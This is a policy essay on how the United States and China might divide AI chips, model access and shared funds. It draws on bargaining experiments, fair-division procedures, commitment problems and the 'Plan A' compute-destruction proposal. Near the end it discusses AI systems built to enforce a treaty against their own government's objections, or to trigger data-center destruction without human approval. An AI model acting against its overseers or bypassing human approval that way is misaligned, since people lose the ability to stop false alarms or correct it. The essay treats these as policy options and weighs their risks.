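The simplest rule for sharing access is that everyone may use the same models on the same terms. But the same price is a heavier burden in poorer countries. A subscription of $200 a month equals less than 3 percent of output per person in the United States and about 90 percent in India. A promise of equal use, such as a daily allowance for each person, would fix that, but the developer could quietly slow the service or supply a weaker model. Users could run tests to detect this, though they might not know what the developer's own staff were using. Publishing the model file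 avoids the problem because every user has the same copy. It also removes the developer's ability to stop misuse, so governments are least likely to accept it for the most dangerous systems.

Money is the easiest to divide. Both sides can check that a payment arrived, it keeps its value better than a chip, and it can be split in any proportion. The dispute then shifts to the total to be divided, since companies can hide profits and governments can define them narrowly. A share of sales is harder to manipulate than a share of profits. If two countries put 5 percent of all AI chip sales into a fund, both could check the total against buyers' and sellers' records.

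A fund like that would suit most of the world better than it would suit China and the United States. Hashim thought $2 billion was too little for chips that strengthen a rival, and a larger sum might not have changed his mind. Beijing would probably feel the same about a payment from Washington for stopping its most advanced AI program.

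## What if each side finds a different rule obvious?

Two governments that set up a joint fund would still need a rule for splitting it. A rule based on GDP would favor the United States if GDP were measured at market exchange rates, and China if it were measured at purchasing power parity. Each government could pick the measure that favors it and sincerely consider it the natural choice.

### One file, two readings

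People tend to favor whichever rule pays them more, as David Messick and Keith Sentis found in an experiment described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997). Participants were told that one person had earned $25 for 7 hours of work and had to name fair pay for another who had worked 10. Equal pay would be $25, and pay at the same hourly rate would be $35.71. Participants named an average of $30.29, about halfway between the two rules, when someone else had worked the 10 hours, and $35.24 when they had worked the 10 hours themselves.

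Babcock and colleagues studied how this affects negotiations. They gave pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. In each pair, one student played the plaintiff, suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file.

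Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for a close guess, so the students apparently believed what they wrote. In earlier experiments with such cases, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. In the 1997 study, the two guesses differed on average by $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and by $41,800 in the 10 that failed to settle.

Stubborn people might both guess high and refuse to settle, so this gap alone does not prove that biased guesses cause failure. Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe an experiment that addressed this problem. Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others learned it only after reading the file and making their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in *Biased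 judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and found a much smaller effect in the same direction, though one of their statistical analyses favored no effect.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides listed the districts they considered comparable to their own, and their lists showed a self-serving bias. Talks failed more often where the bias was larger. Autor cautions that some of the answers may have been tactical. A government that prefers one exchange rate to another is choosing its comparison in much the same way.

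Warning people about the bias did not help. They expected it in their opponents but thought they were immune. Listing the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. When Babcock and colleagues asked students to do this, only 1 of 23 pairs failed to settle, compared with 9 of 26 pairs who didn't do the exercise. Two delegations could easily do the same, although each would have to keep its list secret. Students don't have to defend a settlement to a legislature, so the effect on governments would probably be smaller.

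### The principles that climate negotiators support

In *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations* (2009), Lange, Löschel and colleagues looked for the same pattern among countries. They asked people around the world who worked on climate policy how strongly the main parties supported various rules for sharing the burden of cutting emissions. Each party's estimated costs under the rules largely explained which ones it seemed to support.

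The European Union looked like an exception. According to *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, an earlier version of the paper, respondents thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries and attributed this largely to fairness. But the exemption would have cost the United States and Russia much more than it cost the EU. On AI, China would be taking a similar position if it proposed that countries pay into a global fund in proportion to their installed compute, because it would pay 10 percent of the total and the United States would pay 72 percent.

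Lange and colleagues also model how such arguments could affect the outcome. Suppose two equally strong parties would normally split a surplus evenly, but one of them can cite a respectable principle that gives it 70 percent. In the model, that party gets between 50 and 70 percent, and its share rises with the weight the principle carries. Governments therefore have a reason to look for principles that favor them, even if they believe in none of them.

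The survey measured what people thought each party supported, and their loyalties influenced their answers. Respondents were more likely to attribute good motives to their own region and to regions that backed the rule they preferred. American and Chinese officials might therefore each see their own country's proposal as principled and the other's as a maneuver.

In the model, appeals to fairness are purely tactical, whereas the students in the lawsuit seem to have been sincere. Someone who makes a fairness claim as a tactic will drop it for a good enough offer. Someone who believes the claim may not, and will regard a low offer as an insult. Negotiators usually can't tell whether the other side is sincere.

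### Two fair rules and no deal

Even parties with no selfish motive can fail to cooperate if they use different principles to choose among deals that would benefit them all. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call this difference in principles "normative disagreement" in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*.

In one of their games, two players each choose plan B or plan S without communicating. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, they get nothing. A player who wants the largest total chooses B, because its total is 5 and S's is 4. A player who wants to help whoever is worse off chooses S. If the players follow different principles, both get nothing, even if each follows the principle that favors the other.

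Stastny and colleagues tested this with computer programs that learned separately and then played each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, programs from different training runs usually cooperated. In games like the one above, they did much worse, especially if they had learned to maximize different measures of welfare.

In a more complicated game, the programs also mistook disagreement for cheating. Two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins took both players to collect and benefited one more than the other, so a player designed to limit inequality sometimes took a coin alone to narrow the gap. Its partner, which was maximizing their combined payoff, classified this as defection and punished it. If China built extra data centers to restore what it considered its fair share, Washington might also treat this as cheating and retaliate.

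One remedy was to give each program a list of acceptable principles. When a program detected that its partner was following a different principle, it picked again at random from its own list. In the simpler game, coordination then failed only when the two lists shared no principle. But a flexible program paired with a rigid one always ended up following the rigid one's principle. A government with several acceptable rules would therefore have a reason to pretend it had only one.

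People who can talk do better than these programs. In Roth's lottery-ticket experiments, a second plausible rule did not by itself make talks fail much more often. But Roth's players had only two simple rules to consider and a few dollars at stake.

### Bargaining over the rule itself

If two sides propose different rules, they could treat the choice of rule as a bargaining problem of its own, as Van Damme did in *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986). Each side names a rule. If the two rules give different splits, neither side may receive more than its own rule has just given it, and both sides apply their rules again to the deals that remain. They repeat this until the two rules give the same split.

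In the 70 percent example, suppose the United States names the Nash solution, 69:31, and China names Kalai–Smorodinsky, 65:35. Each side can now get no more than the rule it named would give it, which is 6,885 units for the United States and 3,489 for China. The Nash solution stays the same because removing deals it didn't pick doesn't affect it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution changes because it depends on the most each side could get, and the new limits have lowered both amounts. It moves to 67:33, then to 68:32, and eventually to 69:31. Van Damme proved that, in this game, each side does best by naming the Nash solution.

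The proof covers few of the rules that governments would propose. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* considers only rules that are efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and "risk sensitive", meaning that a party does better when its opponent is more afraid of risk. Rules that give each side the same number of chips, or a share based on population or GDP, don't qualify because they don't depend on the parties' utilities. The procedure can also waste part of the surplus for some pairs of rules. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) fixed this with a modified version.

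A larger difficulty is that both governments would first have to accept the procedure. If China's experts can work out that it leads to a 31 percent share, China will object to the procedure as strongly as it would to the share.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, offers a policy that doesn't require the players to agree on a rule. In his example, two players get 8 each without a deal. The first thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. If the first player gives in, others will learn that they can gain by having a convenient idea of fairness. But the first player can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 and the second 11. The second player then gains nothing by insisting, because it gets less than the 12 it could have had, and both still do better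 than 8.

In a later work of fiction, Yudkowsky adapted this policy to take-it-or-leave-it offers by adding chance. Suppose the responder thinks that 50 out of 100 is fair but gets an offer of 40, which leaves the proposer with 60. If the responder accepts with a probability of 5/6, the proposer gets 60 × 5/6 = 50 on average. With a probability just below that, the proposer would have done better to offer half. In general, a responder who considers *f* fair and is offered *x* accepts with a probability just under

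(100 − *f*)/(100 − *x*).

The table shows the averages at the limit, when the responder considers 50 fair.

| Offer | Chance of accepting | Proposer gets | Responder gets | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 40 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| 30 | 71% | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 10 | 56% | 50 | 6 | 44 |

A responder who refused every offer below 50 would get nothing in the last three rows. This policy does better and still gives the proposer no reason to make a low offer. It also works whether the proposer is greedy or sincere, so the responder doesn't have to guess which.

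Offers can often fail even when both sides are sincere. If the United States believes a 70:30 split is fair and China believes 50:50 is fair, an American offer of 30 percent fails 29 percent of the time, although neither side is trying to exploit the other. In the race model, a smaller risk of rejection is enough to deter such an offer, because rising from 5,000 units to 7,000 adds little to American utility compared with what a race would take away. China could accept with a probability of just under 86 percent, which still leaves a 14 percent chance of a race that neither country wants.

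A government is also unlikely to draw a random number and then reject a treaty it would rather sign. If the two sides could resume talks the next day, the refusal would not deter anyone. The policy is better suited to small, recurring deals, such as each year's division of a joint fund, where one failure does little damage and each side can gradually learn what the other will accept.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested a less wasteful version, in which each side gets what the other considers its fair share. The United States would get 50 and China 30, and neither could raise its own share by claiming more. The remaining 20 could go to other countries. Another commenter pointed out that a party could then hurt the other without losing anything itself, which is a serious weakness between rivals. The United States could declare that 95 percent was its fair share and leave China with 5.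 Under Yudkowsky's original policy, each more extreme demand also leaves the party that makes it worse off.

### Procedures that do not name a share

Some procedures let two parties divide things without first agreeing on a percentage.

| Procedure | What it needs | Chips | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-choose | Equal claims | For a mixed stock | Poor fit | Same as halving |
| Adjusted winner | Several goods and secret, honest valuations | As part of a package | As part of a package | As part of a package |
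| Lottery | A draw both trust and a fixed list of outcomes | For items nobody can split | For who gets a new model first | Possible, but averaging is safer |
| Averaging | A fixed list of rules | If both accept the unit | Only for limits on use | Good fit |
| Single text | A mediator both accept | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In **cut-and-choose**, one side divides and the other picks, as with the seabed treaty's reserved areas. If the divider makes two parts that it values equally, each side gets what it considers at least half. Two governments could use this method to divide jointly owned data centers of different ages and sizes.

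The procedure can avoid naming each side's share only because it assumes the shares are equal, so a government that thinks it deserves 70 percent would not take part. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the other side receives, which matters to a state that fears its rival's chips as much as it values its own. The procedure is poorly suited to dividing access to AI because the developer could slow the service afterward.

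**Adjusted winner.** Steven Brams, a political scientist, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician, designed this procedure for dividing several goods at once. Each side distributes 100 points among the goods according to how much it wants them. Suppose the United States and China are dividing a joint stock of chips, a cash fund and a set of lunar mining sites:

| Good | US points | China's points |
|---|---|---|
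| Chips | 50 | 40 |
| Cash | 20 | 45 |
| Lunar sites | 30 | 15 |

Each good first goes to the side that gave it more points. The United States gets the chips and the sites, worth 80 points to it, and China gets the cash, worth 45. The side that is ahead then hands over goods until the totals match, starting with the one that the two sides value most similarly, which here is the chips. The United States gives up 39 percent of them, and each side ends up with about 61 of its own points, compared with 50 if they had halved everything.

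One side can gain by lying if it knows the other's points. If American intelligence learned China's list, the United States could claim to value the chips at 41 points, the cash at 43 and the sites at 16. It would then get 85 percent of the chips and all the sites, worth about 73 points on its true scale, while China got 51. Both governments would have to submit their lists in secret and at the same time, and trust that nobody had stolen theirs. Like cut-and-choose, the usual version assumes the two sides have equal claims.

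Two sides can flip a coin to decide whose rule applies. Stastny and colleagues consider this the most reasonable solution in a symmetric game, such as one with payoffs of 3 and 2 under one plan and 2 and 3 under the other. In their unequal game, a coin toss between the plans gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which is the best result by Nash's standard. A player who cares only about the total or only about the worse-off player would still object.

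Both sides have to fix the list of outcomes before the toss, because otherwise each would propose a rule that gave it everything. Under the race model's utilities, a toss between 50:50 and 70:30 is worth about 5,916 units to the United States and 3,873 to China. A guaranteed 60:40 split would give them 6,000 and 4,000, so a lottery makes little sense for dividing money. It is more useful for decisions that can't be split, such as which country hosts a joint laboratory or chairs an inspection body first.

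Bargainers already do something like averaging. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining: Theory and Widespread Evidence from the Field*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues studied offers in seven real settings, including used-car sales, injury claims and trade tariffs, and found that people in all of them favored offers halfway between the two most recent ones. This is good evidence that people find the midpoint natural even when they disagree about other things.

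Taking the midpoint also rewards exaggeration. If China asks for an equal split and the United States asks for 70 percent, the average gives the United States 60. If the United States asks for 90 instead, it gets 70. It would help to limit the choice to rules based on public statistics, as the IMF does when it blends the two GDP measures. Each government could still argue about which rules belonged on the list, but neither could invent a number. The same method works for chips once both sides agree how to count them. For access, negotiators could average two proposed usage limits, but they couldn't average opposing views on whether to publish a model's files.

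In the **single-text method**, a mediator drafts the whole agreement, asks both sides what is wrong with it, and revises it until it seems unlikely to get better. Each side then has to accept or reject the whole text. At Camp David in 1978, US President Jimmy Carter's team wrote about 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed.

A single text suits negotiators who sincerely disagree about fairness, because neither side has to endorse the other's principle. A package might give the United States more of the chips and China more of the cash, and each government could explain it at home using the rule it preferred. A single text is also the only method in the table that could cover chips, access and money along with inspections and export controls.

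This method depends heavily on the mediator, who chooses where the first draft starts and whose complaints to take seriously. Carter could also offer Egypt and Israel American aid. No outside government is rich enough to influence the United States and China with aid, and many of the governments with the technical knowledge to draft such a deal are American allies or want a share for themselves.

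## Would an agreed split hold once one side pulled ahead?

The United States and China might agree on a split, but nobody could force them to keep to it. If the United States gained a decisive lead five years later, it could take back whatever it had promised China, and Chinese negotiators would know this before they signed. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and cannot bind itself in advance.

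### Fearing the peace

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that commitment problems can cause wars even between states that understand each other perfectly. A declining state may attack a rising one because it fears the peace it will have to accept once the other is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing".

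Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to break an agreed split. Suppose China has an even chance of winning a war today, and the war would destroy a fifth of what the two countries are dividing. Fighting now is then worth 40 percent of the total to China (0.5 × 0.8). If its chance of winning is about to fall to 5 percent, the United States will soon be able to get 76 percent by fighting (0.95 × 0.8), so from then on it will leave China no more than 24 percent. If both countries care mainly about the long run, a temporary American concession can't make up the difference. China does better by fighting now, even though both countries would prefer a lasting equal split.

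In general, if war destroys a fraction *d* of the total, patient states risk war when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points in this example. A gradual shift is less dangerous because the two sides can adjust their bargain a little at a time.

States that break treaties usually lose trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore these penalties. If only one country develops superintelligence, the essay estimates a more than 50 percent chance that it would gain such an advantage. It adds that other countries could welcome a rival's superintelligence if they were guaranteed a share of the wealth.

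A concession can also cause the shift in power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Powell describes Fearon's result that the two sides can keep bargaining if each concession changes the balance only slightly. One country could transfer chips to another in installments, but the files of a leading AI model would arrive all at once.

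### From even odds to 95 percent

In the Forethought race model, an equal split holds even after a large shift in the odds. The table shows the American position as the United States pulls ahead.

| American odds of winning | Smallest share the US prefers to racing | Value of an equal split to the US, compared with racing | Surplus, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 50 times as much | 98% |
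| 80% | 16% | 3.2 times as much | 84% |
| 90% | 40% | 1.3 times as much | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.8 times as much | 37% |

At 95 percent, which is above the 92 percent limit, the United States would rather race than accept half. A deal is still possible because China would accept almost any share. If the two countries renegotiated and split the surplus equally, the United States would get 8,154 of the 10,000 units and China would get 1,846.

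Suppose both countries sign when their odds of winning the race are even, and expect to renegotiate once one pulls ahead. Each thinks it is equally likely to become the leader, with 95 percent odds of winning, or the country behind. The expected renegotiation is then worth as much to each country as 3,880 guaranteed units, which is less than the 5,000 the agreement promises but much more than the 100 the race is worth. If they instead expect the leader to abandon the deal and race, signing gains them nothing. An agreement can therefore be worth having even if nobody believes the shares will last, provided the leader renegotiates instead of racing.

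### Making a promise hard to break

Forethought considers several ways to enforce a deal between great powers. The one closest to past arms control is balanced growth, in which both countries expand in the agreed proportion and each retaliates if the other builds too much. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about the future to pass up a quick gain. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped by limiting missile defenses, so that neither superpower could attack and then shield itself from retaliation.

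A state that does not survive the first breach cannot retaliate, and Fearon shows that no prospect of future cooperation solves this. Inspectors can count data centers, but Forethought worries that a country could secretly build up the technologies it needs to break away. If openness showed a government how far behind it was, that government might also become more willing to attack.

The two countries could renegotiate in stages, with a first agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years. This limits the damage from a bad bargain, and a similar review clause helped make the Antarctic Treaty acceptable. But whichever country is stronger at the next round will get better terms. Both know this, so they may spend the final years competing to be the stronger one until the original deal collapses. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander would not count on any AI agreement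 lasting very long. He notes that American and Russian limits on long-range missiles held for a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years.

Governments could also bind themselves by building AI systems that would carry out the agreement even if the government that built them objected. Such a system could impose a small penalty for a small breach, or damage its own country's assets if that country defected. But each government would have to check that the other's system worked this way, which is probably harder than counting chips.

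The most ambitious remedy is a jointly built enforcer, an AI-controlled military strong enough to deter both countries. Nobody has managed to create a world police force, partly because whoever captured it could rule everyone else. Forethought hopes that two rivals could design an AI enforcer together and make it tamper-proof. Its essay on policing space settlements describes a dilemma that would also apply here. Identical enforcers could all have the same bug, but using many designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one of ten independent designs was flawed would be about 10 percent.

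Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these methods would work, but recognizes that leaders may find them too strange. They would also have to trust the methods before anyone had much experience with them, because the surplus from a deal is largest at the start.

A rising state can also limit its own strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs as examples. Fearon adds that in classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains so that they would not attack.

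By this logic, the division of chips affects whether a division of money will last. If the United States kept most of the compute and promised China half the income, China would depend on American goodwill for every payment. Equal limits on compute would keep the odds closer to even and make the promise to share income easier to believe.

### Holding each other's compute hostage

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction, meaning that the United States and China could each destroy the data centers the other builds after the deal. Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in his 80,000 Hours interview, which Rodriguez and Cox wrote up. The number of chips keeps growing under the plan while the most dangerous research stops, so if the deal collapsed, the two countries would have far more compute for a new race than they had before the deal. Destroying the new chips would put them roughly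 back where they started.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's own figures to estimate the danger. World compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

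One version of the plan gives each country a switch that disables the other's new chips. A cruder version puts American data centers in a country such as Mongolia and Chinese ones in a country such as Canada, within reach of the rival's troops. Kokotajlo thinks losing a remote site would be less likely to start a world war than a missile strike near Washington. He wants the step to seriously harm the country that takes it, so that neither country uses it in a dispute over tariffs.

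Critics doubt that the prospect of losing its own data centers would stop a state from misusing its power to destroy its rival's. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a scenario in which China's economy comes to depend less on AI chips than the American one does. China could then trigger the destruction of both sides' data centers and still come out ahead. An erratic president could also trigger it for reasons unrelated to AI. A government that signed the agreement would be accepting a definite danger from its main rival to avoid a less certain one from AI.

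Forethought worries more that nobody would respond to a breach when they should. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would strike in return. The same reasoning could stop China from destroying American data centers after an American breach, because China would then lose its own data centers. Both countries would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could quickly replace the chips, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy.

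Acting would even leave China weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A, the United States has 35 percent of world compute in 2040 and China has 20 percent. Only the chips in storage would survive, and these match each country's holdings before the deal, 80 percent for the United States and 8 percent for China. The American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. An American government that cared mostly about relative strength would have its own motive for misuse.

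Kokotajlo accepts that a country might find the sacrifice too great. He thinks governments would hold back only if they judged the danger to be modest, after having had years to study each other's research. This is a reasonable argument for Plan A over no deal, but it assumes that governments would judge the danger correctly.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could trigger the destruction without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the chance for a person to stop a false alarm. Forethought leans toward limiting chips from the start instead and letting software improve slowly, so that there is less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

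### What an obvious rule adds

Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and both sides know that it can. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts this with AI, where the only alarm might come from experts who often disagree.

A simple, countable share would make a breach easier to recognize. Suppose each country may install 50 units of compute a year, and inspectors find that one has installed 60. Both governments know that it broke the limit and by how much, so the other can add 10 units and stop there. If the rule instead tied each country's share to its odds of winning, 60 units might be a breach or might reflect an honest estimate of those odds, and retaliation could itself look like a breach.

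Counting chips could miss a decisive lead, however, because a country could gain one from a better algorithm without installing more chips.

An obvious rule, such as equal shares, also provides a default during renegotiation. If equal shares stay in force until both governments agree to change them, the leader can get more only by threatening to leave. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning the race, that threat is weak, because in the race model an equal split is still worth about three times as much to the leader as racing.

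A split that ignores shifts in power may break down sooner than one that adjusts to them. Japan left the naval treaties when their fixed ratios no longer suited its plans. In the race model, giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning would avoid this problem. A leader with a 95 percent chance would get 9,500 units from the deal, compared with 6,310 from racing. But such a rule would encourage the race that the deal is supposed to stop.

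One compromise would be to let the leader's share rise to a fixed maximum. How much this helps depends on how governments value resources. If their utility is logarithmic, raising the leader's share from 50 to 65 percent keeps it in the deal until its odds of winning reach about 95 percent, instead of 92. If utility follows a square root, the same change raises that threshold from about 70 percent to 80. A flexible rule would therefore add little stability if governments are very averse to risk, and more if they are bolder.

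### Agreeing early without settling everything

The falling surplus is a strong argument for an early deal, but negotiators would be dividing things that nobody yet understands. Forethought compares the danger to letting children sign long-term employment contracts, since children may agree willingly without appreciating what they are giving up. Governments might also depend on advice from AI systems they don't fully understand or trust.

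Forethought suggests safeguards such as an expiry date and a limit on which resources the deal covers. For private deals about the future, it also suggests letting an AI model that the parties have agreed on cancel terms that were clearly unwise when they signed. Such a clause would be risky between rival states, because the country that had pulled ahead would gain the most from finding a mistake in the terms.

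The two countries could instead guarantee each other a minimum. Suppose each is guaranteed a tenth of the total and they race for the other 80 percent. The winner gets 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. At even odds, this has the same utility as 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 5,000 from an equal split and 100 from no deal. The winner would also be less tempted to break this promise. Breaking an equal split would double its resources, but taking back the loser's tenth would add only 11 percent. But both countries would still be racing, and the guarantee wouldn't make the AI they built any safer.
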